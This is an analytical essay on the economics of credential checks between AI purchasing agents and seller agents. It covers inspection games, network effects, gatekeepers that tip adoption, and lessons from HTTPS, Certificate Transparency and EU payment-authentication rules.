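Optional checking becomes useful when the agent gives better terms to sellers that pass. The pump maker could pay verified sellers in advance and all others only after delivery. An impostor without a credential could still get an order, but it wouldn't be paid unless it delivered. An honest seller without a credential would keep the sale but wait longer for payment.

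Verified sellers could also get more freedom to negotiate. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a buyer and a seller that each set limits for their agents in advance. Both set rigid limits if neither can verify the other, but better proof lets them give their agents more discretion. The result is theoretical and has no field data behind it, but it fits the pump maker's purchase, since the pump maker could safely let its agent place larger orders with companies it can hold to a deal.

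An agent that checks credentials without requiring them can also record how many honest sellers present them. Its owner can use that record to estimate *s*, which is needed to tell when requiring credentials would become worthwhile. In Prakash's protocol, the switch takes one setting, which makes an MCP server reject callers that present no credentials.

### When someone else bears the loss

The formula assumes that whoever decides about the check also suffers the loss. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes what can happen when someone else bears it. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently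 because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

In the spare-parts example, a verifier that bears only a quarter of the $100 loss has a threshold of 96 per cent instead of 81. If it bears less than 5 per cent of the loss, its expected loss is smaller than the cost of the check, so requiring the check is never worthwhile, however many sellers hold credentials.

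Something similar could easily happen with purchasing agents. The software firm that sells the agent chooses its default settings, and it has a reason to make them lax. Strict settings bring the firm complaints about failed orders, and it never has to repay the pump maker for money lost because of lax ones.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, never take part in a transaction and so have no chance to check anything. Some counterparties also prefer not to know, such as a money launderer or a platform that hosts AI-generated content without asking where it came from. Even an honest business may prefer not to know, because others can't easily blame it for what it never asked about. These are legal arguments without data on how often each case occurs, but the incentives they describe are familiar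 from banking.

Proof can also benefit someone other than the one who supplies it. In Xie's model, sellers supply too little proof if they ignore the inspections it saves buyers, but they can also supply too much if it mainly helps them charge higher prices.

### When impostors become rare

When checking is widespread, it reduces the number of impostors, which weakens each verifier's reason to check. Suppose every honest seller holds a credential, so that requiring one turns no honest seller away. The condition for checking then reduces to *qL* > *c*, meaning the expected loss to impostors must exceed the cost of the check. With a $100 loss and a 10-cent check, impostors must make up more than 0.1 per cent of sellers. Once general checking has pushed their share below that, any single verifier saves money by skipping the check.

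Game theorists call this conflict the inspection game. In the version that Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out, a crime brings a gain *g*, and an offender who is caught pays a penalty *p*, which is larger than *g*. An inspection costs *k* and earns the inspector *r* if it catches someone. If inspectors always inspect, nobody offends, so inspecting is a waste. If they never inspect, crime pays. The only equilibrium is a mixture:

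- crime rate = *k* / *r*
- inspection rate = *g* / *p*

In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty leads inspectors to inspect less often and doesn't reduce crime. Making inspection easier does reduce crime, so the effort of checking matters even though it hardly affects the threshold early on.

Ishikawa and Fontanari then let both sides copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and high penalties make crime more likely to disappear, except where inspectors are extremely rare compared with potential offenders. Penalties are also weak against an impostor that can return under another name. The smaller the penalty is relative to the gain, the closer the required inspection rate comes to 100 per cent.

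Blockchain researchers call a related problem the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states it as a theorem about verifiers who are paid to check other people's work. If nobody cheats and checking costs anything, a verifier does best to report success without checking. But if no verifier checks, cheating becomes profitable. So if honest work always passes, no system of rewards can produce a stable outcome in which everyone always works and checks honestly. Unlike these verifiers, the pump maker loses its own money when it misses an impostor, so it has a reason to check until impostors become very rare.

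Some operators openly rely on others to check. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) quotes an operator that helps run several blockchains but doesn't review their code. The operator is content if 5 or 10 per cent of the other operators review it, though it knows of no proof that they do. It focuses more on the stakes, and says that some operators do review the code on a valuable network.

In July 2015, roughly half of the Bitcoin network's computing power was adding blocks of transactions without fully validating the earlier ones, and several invalid blocks went through. Nathan Wilcox argued on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist that a single miner gains by skipping the check while all the others make it, but that the risk becomes very high if everyone reasons this way. Garzik (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, replied that the miners with invalid blocks had lost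 income. Such losses give miners a reason to start checking again, but only after the invalid blocks have done damage.

An agent is less likely to skip checks when they regularly turn up failures. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests for blockchain verifiers that otherwise almost never encounter fraud. The pump maker could likewise send offers with broken signatures to its own agent and count how many it accepts. Random checks can also deter cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if an inspector has a limited number of inspections and can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

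Fraud can become rare when the law requires firms to make the check, as it does for European payments. The EU's banking authority reports that fraud was about 0.002 per cent of the value of payments in 2024 (EBA, 2025). If the same rate applied to $100 purchases, the expected loss on each would be a fifth of a cent, and a firm that considered only that loss would drop a 10-cent check. But the rate is low partly because firms aren't free to drop the check.

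### Incompatible schemes and visible mistakes

A credential counts towards *s* only if the verifier can read it and trusts its issuer. Otsuka and colleagues found that products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats, roots of trust and delegation rules. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that companies' agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers under their own schemas. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the underlying standards are mature, but that no issuer is trusted widely enough to make agent credentials meaningful.

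Fragmentation among credential schemes can be enough to make an agent skip the check. Suppose 60 per cent of honest sellers hold credentials, split evenly among three schemes, and 5 per cent of all sellers are impostors. A purchasing agent that supports one scheme can check 20 per cent of honest sellers, far below the 48 per cent at which requiring a check becomes worthwhile. An agent that supports all three can check 60 per cent, which is above the threshold, but someone then has to maintain three sets of software and decide which issuers to trust in each scheme.

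Checks on valid credentials also fail sometimes, for example when a clock is wrong or an issuer's server is down. Europe saw many failures when it began to require strong customer authentication, an extra proof of identity for online payments. EMA (2022), a trade association for electronic money firms, wanted more flexible rules and cited Mastercard data from early 2021 in which about 22 per cent of card payments in browsers and up to 53 per cent of those in apps failed to complete the extra step. Many of these failures probably came from people who gave up or couldn't find their phone. Agents won't fail for those reasons, but expired keys and badly configured servers will still cause failures.

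Managers notice these mistakes much more readily than the benefits, because a late order annoys someone at the pump maker the same day, while a prevented fraud goes unnoticed. In the example where the agent refuses 490 honest sellers and 20 impostors, anyone who reviewed the refusals would find that 96 per cent were mistakes. They could naturally conclude that the check is broken and switch it off, even if each impostor would have cost ten times what an honest deal brings in.

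### Where checking pays even if few others do it

Repeat business is the clearest exception. If the bearing manufacturer tells the pump maker that it signs every message, then *s* is 100 per cent for that one seller. The purchasing agent loses almost nothing by refusing unsigned messages in the manufacturer's name, and the impostor with the new bank account fails even if no other supplier signs anything. Two companies can arrange this between themselves, but it doesn't help with sellers they have never dealt with.

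High-value deals are a less obvious exception, because a higher value barely changes the threshold. For the bearing order, an honest deal might bring $1,000 and an impostor might cost $10,000. Both amounts are 100 times larger than for the spare parts, so the threshold is still about 80 per cent. But the pump maker can now afford a slower check for sellers without a credential. Suppose an employee can telephone the seller, at a number from an independent source, for $20 of working time, and the call always exposes an impostor. With 2 per cent impostors and credentials held by 10 per cent of honest sellers, the average results are:

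| Policy | Result per seller |
|---|---|
| Accept everyone | $780 |
| Refuse anyone without a credential | $98 |
| Telephone everyone | $960 |
| Check credentials and telephone those without one | $962 |

With the call as a fallback, the credential check begins to save money once about 0.5 per cent of honest sellers hold credentials, because each of those sellers saves the pump maker a call. So when *s* is low, the pump maker has reason not to refuse sellers without credentials, but little reason to skip the check for sellers that have them. The gain is only about $2 an order, however, so software that cost $5,000 to install would need some 2,700 orders to pay for itself, which may explain why a company would rely on telephone calls alone. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary checking will spread far enough, but they expect demand for it in high-stakes deals.

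The call would not be worth making for a $10 gain on spare parts. It pays only if the expected loss, *qL*, exceeds $20. If 2 per cent are impostors, more than $1,000 must be at risk. A company could therefore require its agent to get either a credential or a call for orders above a set value, and let smaller orders through without either.

EU payment rules work much like this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment firms skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30 and for payees on the customer's trusted list, but not when the customer changes the list. The same rule at the pump maker would let payments for routine orders go to the manufacturer's usual account without a full check, but require one before any money went to the new account.

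A value limit alone lets an impostor split one large fraud into many small ones. The EU rules therefore include a second limit. A firm can skip the check only while the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. This limit counts all the payer's payments, whoever receives them. A purchasing agent should likewise keep one total for all sellers without credentials, because an impostor can use a new name for every order.

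## Can network effects carry adoption by themselves?

The pump maker can't raise *s*, the share of honest sellers that hold credentials, because each seller decides whether to hold a credential. A credential is worth more to sellers when more buyers require one. This is a network effect, which *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes as a product becoming more useful to each user as others use it.

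Goldberg (2012), in *Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, distinguishes several kinds of network effect. In a direct network effect, users benefit from other users like themselves, as telephone owners do. In a two-sided network effect, two different groups benefit from each other. Credentials mostly have two-sided effects, because a sales agent gains nothing when other sales agents get credentials but does gain when buyers start to require them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, compare a similar case to video recorders and rental shops, where few people wanted either without the other.

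### The holder's decision

Suppose a credential costs a seller *k* a year, including the staff time to look after its keys. The seller's agent encounters *n* buyers a year, a share *r* of them require a credential, and the seller gains *b* from each deal that those buyers would otherwise refuse. The credential pays if

*nrb* > *k*, which means *r* > *k* / (*nb*).

With illustrative values of *k* = $50, *n* = 100 and *b* = $5, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the seller should get a credential if more than 10 of its 100 buyers require one.

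Buyers that check credentials but treat all sellers alike don't count towards *r*, because a credential doesn't win a seller any extra deals with them. Buyers that pay verified sellers sooner do make a credential worth something to the seller, but probably less than $5 a deal.

The seller's threshold is far below the 81 per cent that the purchasing agent faced in the spare-parts example, so sellers are easier to persuade. A seller with a credential can still deal with buyers that don't ask for one, so it risks only the $50, whereas a buyer that requires credentials gives up every honest seller without one.

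### Two stable outcomes

The two thresholds together determine where adoption goes next:

| Buyers that require credentials | Honest sellers that hold them | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 81% | Both shares fall towards zero |
| Over 10% | Under 81% | Sellers join while buyers give up; the faster side decides |
| Under 10% | Over 81% | Buyers join while sellers give up; the faster side decides |
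| Over 10% | Over 81% | Both shares rise |

Adoption therefore settles at a level where either almost nobody takes part or almost everybody does. When almost nobody takes part, a seller that buys a credential wastes $50, and a buyer that requires one turns away nearly every honest seller. When almost everybody takes part, a seller without a credential saves $50 but loses up to $500 in deals, and a buyer that stops checking earns $7.80 per seller instead of $9.70. A few buyers may still skip the check once impostors are very rare, but sellers will keep their credentials as long as more than 10 per cent of buyers require them.

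Agents today are close to the lower outcome, judging by how few publish a card or sign a request.

The upper outcome is better overall. Buyers gain $1.90 per encounter and sellers pay about 50 cents, for a net gain of roughly $1.40. But sellers don't share in it unless buyers pass some of it on. They made the same sales before anyone required credentials, and now they pay $50 a year to keep making them. So sellers as a group have little reason to start adopting credentials, even though each will do so once enough buyers require them.

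In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry couldn't get stuck with an inferior standard if all firms had the same preferences and complete information, but that it could if information was incomplete. Buyers and sellers of spare parts meet neither condition, because they want different things and neither side knows what the other is planning.

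### How one gatekeeper can tip both sides

A gatekeeper is a party that handles much of the traffic and can refuse any agent without a credential. Suppose an online marketplace handles 15 per cent of every seller's encounters and announces that, from January, it will admit only agents with credentials.

1. The share of encounters that require a credential, *r*, rises from zero to 15 per cent.
2. A credential now earns each seller 100 × 0.15 × $5 = $75 a year and costs $50, so sellers get one.
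3. The share of honest sellers with credentials passes 81 per cent.
4. The buyers behind the other 85 per cent of encounters now earn more by requiring credentials too.
5. As they do so, *r* approaches 100 per cent, and the marketplace could drop its rule without reversing the change.

A marketplace with 8 per cent of encounters would fail on its own because a credential would earn only $40, but two such marketplaces would succeed if they accepted the same credential.

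The advance notice is important because if the rule took effect overnight, the marketplace would turn away every seller on the first day. The pump maker couldn't copy this strategy because most sellers wouldn't spend $50 to keep such a small customer.

A real requirement of this kind had mixed results. Ozment and Schechter report that Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts a web connection and authenticates the site. Merchants and banks adopted it widely, but most other sites didn't. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates HTTPS needs, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. Two conditions for wider adoption were missing. Sites that took no card payments never faced the requirement, so *r* stayed at zero for them, and browsers, which were the verifiers, kept accepting sites without HTTPS. The 15 per cent example works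 only because every seller uses the marketplace and the remaining buyers respond once sellers hold credentials.

### Unequal agents and clusters

Real sellers differ greatly in size, which changes their thresholds:

| Encounters a year | Share of buyers that must require credentials | Does the 15% marketplace move this seller? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | No |
| 50 | 20% | No |
| 100 | 10% | Yes |
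| 1,000 | 1% | Yes |

The marketplace leads sellers with at least 67 encounters a year to adopt credentials. That may be enough to spread adoption further, because buyers respond to the share of honest offers that come with a credential, and large sellers make more offers. If the larger sellers make 85 per cent of honest offers, the other buyers start to require credentials, and most of the smaller sellers then adopt them. If the larger sellers make only 70 per cent, adoption stalls halfway. They keep their credentials for the marketplace, while other buyers continue to accept sellers without them. Differences in seller size can therefore create a third stable outcome, between almost no adoption and almost full adoption.

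Buyers also differ in how many impostors they face. If 10 per cent of the sellers a buyer meets are impostors, it loses money by accepting everyone and does better to stop buying from strangers. Once about 1 per cent of honest sellers hold a credential, it does better still by requiring one. If such buyers account for more than 10 per cent of encounters, they could take the marketplace's role in driving adoption, provided a few sellers already have credentials for some other reason.

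Adoption is also easier within a cluster, a group whose members trade mostly with each other. Suppose car-parts makers account for 5 per cent of all encounters but have 90 per cent of their own encounters with each other. If their trade association persuades them all to adopt, 90 per cent of the buyers each seller in the group meets will require a credential, and 90 per cent of the honest sellers each buyer meets will hold one. Both figures are above the thresholds, so the arrangement lasts even if nobody else joins. But sellers outside the group meet its requirement in only about 0.5 per cent of their encounters, far too few to persuade them to adopt.

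Ozment and Schechter give examples of both effects. SSH, a secure way to log in to a remote computer, spread easily because organisations used it mainly on their own machines and got nearly the full benefit at once. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and fax then spread to everyone else. By 2006, IPsec, which can protect any internet connection, had spread mainly inside companies' private networks, where its use gave outsiders no reason to adopt it.

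### When a missing credential becomes a warning sign

At present a missing credential says almost nothing about a seller. It says more as honest sellers adopt, because impostors make up a growing share of those without one. If impostors can't get credentials, their share among sellers that present none is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)),

where *q* is still the share of impostors among all sellers. With *q* = 2 per cent, the result is:

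| Honest sellers with credentials | Impostors among sellers without one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 67% |

The figure hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. In the spare-parts example, dealing with an impostor costs a buyer ten times what an honest deal earns, so the buyer can expect to lose money on a seller without a credential once the chance that the seller is an impostor exceeds 1 in 11. That happens when about 80 per cent of honest sellers hold credentials. This calculation differs from the earlier one but gives nearly the same threshold, and the cost of the check accounts for the small difference.

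A single company can make a missing credential a warning sign much sooner. The bearing manufacturer, for example, could tell the pump maker that it signs every message. To reach strangers as well, Ozment and Schechter propose that a company publish this statement in its domain name records, protected by signatures on those records. Buyers the manufacturer has never dealt with could then immediately reject unsigned messages in its name, even if few other companies sign.

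However, the statement protects only the manufacturer's own name. An impostor can still pose as a seller that has published no such statement, and a buyer looking for a new supplier would have no reason to reject the impostor.

### How sharp is the tipping point?

In Ozment and Schechter's model, each user adopts as soon as the benefit exceeds a fixed cost, and the benefit never falls as others join. If the benefit starts below the cost, nobody goes first. They list six ways to get adoption started: a requirement for everyone, a requirement for some, bundling with something useful on its own, adoption inside one organisation, agreements to move together, and subsidies. The marketplace is an example of a requirement for some. Subsidising the sellers would also work. If someone paid $40 of each seller's $50 cost, the threshold would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

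In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) simulated how adoption spreads in internet routing. Networks use BGP to tell each other where to send traffic, and a dishonest network can use it to divert other people's data. In the simulation, a few networks adopt a secure version first. Each remaining network then adopts if the immediate gain in security for its own traffic exceeds a cost that is the same for every network. This step repeats until no more networks adopt.

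Chan and colleagues measured both the benefits and drawbacks of adoption as changes in the probability that an attacker can't divert a piece of traffic. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted one secure protocol first, every network joined as long as the drawbacks were equivalent to losing less than 2.3 percentage points of protection. Above that threshold, almost none did. A similarly sudden jump in adoption appeared in every version they tried.

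The choice of early adopters mattered more than their number. Adoption could spread at much higher costs when it started with the 25 best-connected networks than when it started with US government networks or universities, even when those groups were ten times as large. This supports starting with a gatekeeper, since well-connected networks carry traffic for many others.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't express the tipping point in dollars or use it to make a forecast. Assuming the same cost for every network probably also makes the jump in adoption sharper than it would be in practice, as the example with unequal sellers suggests. Their proposal to introduce a protocol in stages, each cheap enough to pay for itself, doesn't depend on the exact figure. A seller might first sign its requests with a key from its own domain, and add a bank's statement about the company later.

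### Protection that weakens the reason to protect

Adoption by others can make adopting less attractive, although these models assume it always makes adopting more attractive. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) shows this with a model of computers that can catch a virus directly or from their neighbours. Each owner buys protection if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

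Weak protection stops direct infection but not infection from neighbours, so it becomes more valuable as the neighbours buy it too. Over a range of prices, either everyone buys it or nobody does. With perfect protection, the virus becomes rarer as more owners buy it, so the remaining owners have less reason to buy. The model then has only one stable outcome, usually with too few owners protected. At some prices, improving the technology reduces the number who buy it.

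Sellers have more reason to hold a credential as more buyers require it. At first, buyers also have more reason to require one as more sellers hold it, but they lose interest once impostors become rare. Network effects can therefore take a market from the tipping point to widespread adoption, but may not keep every buyer requiring credentials afterwards.

In the virus model, owners who buy protection don't have to cut off unprotected neighbours, so the model leaves out the main drawback of checking in the spare-parts example. It better explains why checking might fade late in the process than why checking is slow to start.

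### Competing for business

Adopters may not need to care about security if a credential brings them customers. *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) applies this idea in a model of internet routing. Providers earn money by carrying customers' traffic, and networks that have adopted secure routing choose the secure route when two routes are otherwise equally good. A provider adopts if it expects this preference to raise its customer traffic by more than a set percentage, which represents the cost of adoption. It also gives a simplified version of secure routing to its customers that carry no traffic for others. Such networks make up 85 per cent of the internet.

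In a simulation of about 36,000 networks, five large providers and five content companies adopted first, and the threshold was 5 per cent. By the end, 85 per cent of networks had adopted and 65 per cent of routes were secure. At first, providers joined to take traffic from rivals, and later ones joined to win back traffic they had lost. Most ended with about as much traffic as they started with, while those that never joined lost 13 per cent of theirs on average.

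The result weakens as costs rise. With a threshold of 50 per cent, only 53 per cent of networks adopted even with 200 large early adopters, and nearly all of these were customers that had received the simplified version. About a fifth of providers never adopted even at low cost, because they faced no competition for their customers. Under one assumption about how providers earn money, at least a tenth could benefit from switching security off for some destinations.

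Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, objected on a mailing list for network operators that carrying traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, so providers that manipulate traffic usually try to shed it. He also argued that operators would adopt secure routing for the sake of security, and that the main obstacle was control, because the system's certificates would give the regional registries that hand out internet addresses power over each provider's routing. Goldberg (2011), writing with Schapira, replied under the same title that revenue was one incentive among several and that they had never meant the model as a prediction. They had also varied its assumptions, for example by letting the content companies send up to half of all traffic.

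The reply is fair, but the 85 per cent figure then only illustrates what competition could do if providers want more traffic. Networks have hardly adopted this form of route checking since. Bush's point about control also applies to agents. A seller might refuse a $50 credential that would clearly pay for itself because it distrusts the company that could revoke it.

The rule about equal routes may be more useful for agents than the simulation results. Suppose a purchasing agent has two equally good offers, and only one seller has a credential. Dealing with the verified seller earns $9.90 on average after the check, and dealing with the other earns at most $7.80. So the buyer should choose the verified seller even if almost nobody else holds a credential. Unlike required checking, this policy has no adoption threshold for the buyer, and it doesn't turn away a seller who makes the only offer.

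Adoption is harder to achieve among sellers. Suppose that a rival matches a seller's offer in 24 of the seller's 100 encounters with buyers, and each wins half of these. If every buyer preferred verified sellers, a credential would win the seller 12 extra deals, worth $60. The credential costs $50, so it would pay for itself only if at least 84 per cent of buyers had this preference. For a seller with 1,000 encounters, about 9 per cent would be enough. Large sellers would therefore adopt credentials first, and their rivals would have to follow or lose business. The firms that write purchasing software could start this process by making the preference a default setting, provided that buyers often have comparable offers to choose from.

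### No fitted model for agents

Nobody appears to have fitted a model of this kind to data on software agents. A researcher would need to know how many counterparties require credentials, how many deals agents lose without them, and what a credential costs to maintain. Field measurements so far provide none of these.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives numbers for a network of agents, but they don't show when joining becomes worthwhile. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, runs a registry of agents and proposes a shared public test of whether marketplaces and similar groups follow their own admission rules. The test would count across the network only once at least 101 independent organisations relied on it, spread over at least four separate clusters, with none holding more than 10 per cent of the voting weight. Kroehl chose these thresholds to make the test hard to rig with fake participants.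 The registry held only dozens of agents, too few to show whether adoption has a tipping point.

### Rival standards and lock-in

Rival credential schemes not only weaken a buyer's reason to check but can also keep sellers from joining. Suppose three marketplaces each handle 5 per cent of encounters, and each requires its own credential. Each credential would earn a seller $25 but cost $50, so sellers buy none. If all three marketplaces accepted the same credential, it would earn a seller $75.

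If one scheme does win, it may not be the best. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* describes competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to chance, but later tipping to a monopoly that newcomers find hard to challenge. It adds that buyers' expectations can depend more on history, such as past market shares, than on quality. The first large marketplace to require a credential could therefore make it the standard for everyone, even if it has faults.

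Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, study what happens when a better technology arrives late. In the version that Goldberg presents, identical users arrive at a steady rate, and each chooses either the old technology or the new one for good. Each benefits only from others who made the same choice. If another user is worth the same under both technologies, two conditions follow:

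- Everyone chooses the new technology if its advantage is worth more than *I* + *F* other users.
- Everyone stays with the old one if the advantage is worth less than *I* − *F*.

Here *I* is the number of existing users, and *F* is the number of new users a year divided by the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they must wait for it. Suppose 50,000 agents hold an old credential, 1,000 new agents arrive each year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. *F* is then 10,000. A better credential fails if its advantage is worth less than having 40,000 other users, and succeeds if it is worth more than having 60,000. Between those two values, the outcome depends on what users expect each other to do.

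Staying with an old technology and switching to a new one can both be inefficient. Early adopters bear most of the burden of incompatibility, so a worthwhile change may never begin. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. They use the term excess momentum for cases where new users switch too readily and strand existing users.

Ozment and Schechter cite the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who accept that network effects are widespread but see little evidence that they make markets fail. They argue that owners and negotiators can capture the gains from a better standard. This is plausible if one company owns the standard or a few large firms can strike a bargain, but less plausible if thousands of small sellers would each have to replace a credential.

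Rivals may also choose to make their products compatible. In a model by Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), firms with similar numbers of existing users do this as long as network effects aren't too strong. A firm with a large lead has less reason to, which is a case for agreeing on a common format before any credential scheme pulls ahead.

Agents also have a way out that the 1986 model excludes, because a seller can hold two credentials and a buyer can accept either. Software that translates between schemes could also help, though Goldberg describes work by Choi (1994) in which such converters sometimes block a new technology by making it more comfortable to join the old one. The marketplace with 15 per cent of encounters could reduce the danger by specifying what a credential must prove (who answers for the agent, what it may do, and whether its authority is still in force) and accepting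 any sound scheme that proves it. A better scheme could then replace the first scheme one seller at a time, without passing the 10 per cent threshold again.

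## What did enforcement by browsers, mailbox providers and card networks achieve?

The marketplace that moves a whole market by requiring credentials is an invented example, but browser makers have used this kind of power over websites, mailbox providers over email senders, and card networks over banks and shops. Sound methods had existed for years in each field, but many sites, senders and shops didn't use them. That changed as the browser makers, mailbox providers and card networks began to penalize them for it. It is much less clear how far fraud fell as a result.

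### Web encryption

A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, and most sites used not to have one. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that in April 2016, 30 per cent of about a million active sites accepted an HTTPS connection, and only 5 per cent sent visitors to it by default. The share of page loads that used HTTPS was higher because the busiest sites adopted it first. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 30 to 45 per cent in Chrome in 2015.

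Site owners had good reasons to put off adopting HTTPS. According to *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), an owner had to get a certificate (which could cost hundreds of dollars a year), set up the server, renew the certificate on time, and replace any image or script that still loaded over an unencrypted connection. Visitors saw nothing wrong with a site that didn't use HTTPS.

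Several changes then made HTTPS cheaper or made it more awkward to do without:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine starts to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt starts to give free certificates to the public |
| January 2017 | Chrome shows "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | Chrome shows "Not secure" on every unencrypted page |
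| October 2026 | Chrome asks users before it opens a public site without HTTPS |

By about 2020, 95 to 99 per cent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS. Favouring HTTPS sites in search rankings probably contributed little directly, since it affected fewer than 1 per cent of searches, according to the software company TinyFish. The effects of free certificates and browser warnings are harder to separate.

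### Cheap certificates or warnings?

HTTPS was already growing fast before most of the warnings appeared. Felt and colleagues' figures end in February 2017, a few weeks after the first label and well over a year before the general one. In the last ten months of that period, the share of the million sites that accepted HTTPS rose from 30 to 40 per cent, and the share that used it by default doubled to 10 per cent. Among 100 leading sites outside Google, default use rose from 24 to 44 per cent in a year.

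Felt and colleagues credit the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt, which had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017, and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace that began to support HTTPS. For the leading sites, they credit public demand and new browser features that work only over HTTPS. Withholding those features from other sites was also a mild form of enforcement. Some site owners may also have switched early because they knew more warnings were coming.

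A comparison between hosting companies gives better evidence about cost. In August 2017, Mirian and colleagues checked the million most popular sites and looked separately at the 990,000 below the top 10,000. Of these smaller sites, 45 per cent supported HTTPS, but the share varied greatly with where the site was hosted:

| Host | Smaller sites with HTTPS | What the site owner had to do |
|---|---|---|
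| Cloudflare | 81% | Nothing, and it was free |
| Digital Ocean | 51% | Get and install a certificate |
| OVH | 49% | Nothing, and it was free |
| The owner's own servers | 25% | Everything |
| GoDaddy | 24% | Pay extra on most plans |

All these sites faced the same labels in Chrome, so the labels can't explain the differences. Cost and convenience probably explain a good part of them. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and people who choose Cloudflare may already care more about security. OVH also had a much lower share than Cloudflare, even though its certificates were free and automatic.

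Free certificates did little if site owners still had to install them. Let's Encrypt offered a tool that could install one with a single command on the most common server programs, yet Mirian and colleagues found almost no relationship between running one of those programs and supporting HTTPS. Newer sites weren't much more likely to support it than older ones, so waiting for old sites to close wouldn't have solved the problem.

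Price still mattered to small sites. Let's Encrypt, whose certificates are free, had issued 17 per cent of their certificates but only 4 per cent of those used by the top 10,000 sites. When smaller sites changed certificate authority, they moved to Let's Encrypt 29 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for top sites.

Government orders also influenced adoption. The White House required HTTPS on federal websites, and 18F (2017), a US government technology team, reported that HTTPS use across executive-branch domains had since grown from a clear minority to a clear majority. By then the government was ahead of the private sector, and Chrome had not yet begun labelling every unencrypted page.

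Nobody can measure the effect of the later warnings in the same way, because Chrome applied them to every unencrypted site at once and left no comparison group. The share of encrypted page loads kept rising after July 2018 but levelled off around 2020, with the label still in place. Some of the remaining unencrypted loads are from private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No authority can issue an ordinary certificate for these addresses, because many networks reuse the same ones. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private addresses, the HTTPS share rose from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows and from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux.

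Many of the remaining public sites used an unencrypted address only to redirect visitors to an encrypted one. Visitors never saw the label, so it put no pressure on the sites' owners. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for most of this traffic and found that many hadn't made the change because they hadn't paid attention to it, not because it was especially hard.

Cheap certificates and warnings also depended on each other. Thompson and colleagues write that wide adoption makes stronger measures possible. This matches the purchasing agent's problem, where a verifier that refuses parties without credentials loses most when few honest parties have them. If Chrome had blocked unencrypted sites in 2015, its users would have lost access to more than half of the pages they opened, and many would have changed browsers. Instead, Google started by labeling a few sensitive pages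 and increased the penalty as it affected fewer honest sites.

On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning planned for that month was on by default for all users. Google had first turned it on for people who had chosen extra protection. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 per cent of users saw fewer than three. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for unencrypted sites that a user visits regularly. Users can also click through the warning or turn it off, so Chrome still doesn't block unencrypted sites outright, twelve years after Google began to favour encrypted ones.

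### Rules for certificate authorities

HTTPS also fails if an authority gives an attacker a certificate for someone else's domain. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google's domain, among others. *Mission Accomplished?* (2017) examines the security features that engineers added to HTTPS after such break-ins. One of them, Certificate Transparency, has authorities publicly log the certificates they issue, so that a domain's owner can look for any it didn't request.

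In 2018 Chrome began to require that new certificates be recorded in public logs. The browser checks for signed receipts from the logs and shows a full-page warning if they are missing. Most site owners had nothing to do, because the certificate authorities did the work. There are far fewer authorities than websites, and an authority can hardly sell a certificate that Chrome rejects.

Far fewer sites adopted features that they had to turn on themselves. One setting makes browsers always use HTTPS for a site, and Felt and colleagues found it on 3 per cent of the million sites in February 2017. Another limits which certificates browsers accept for a site, and would also have limited the damage from a case like DigiNotar. Only 0.5 per cent of sites used it, up from 0.4 per cent ten months earlier. Browsers didn't penalise sites for lacking either setting.

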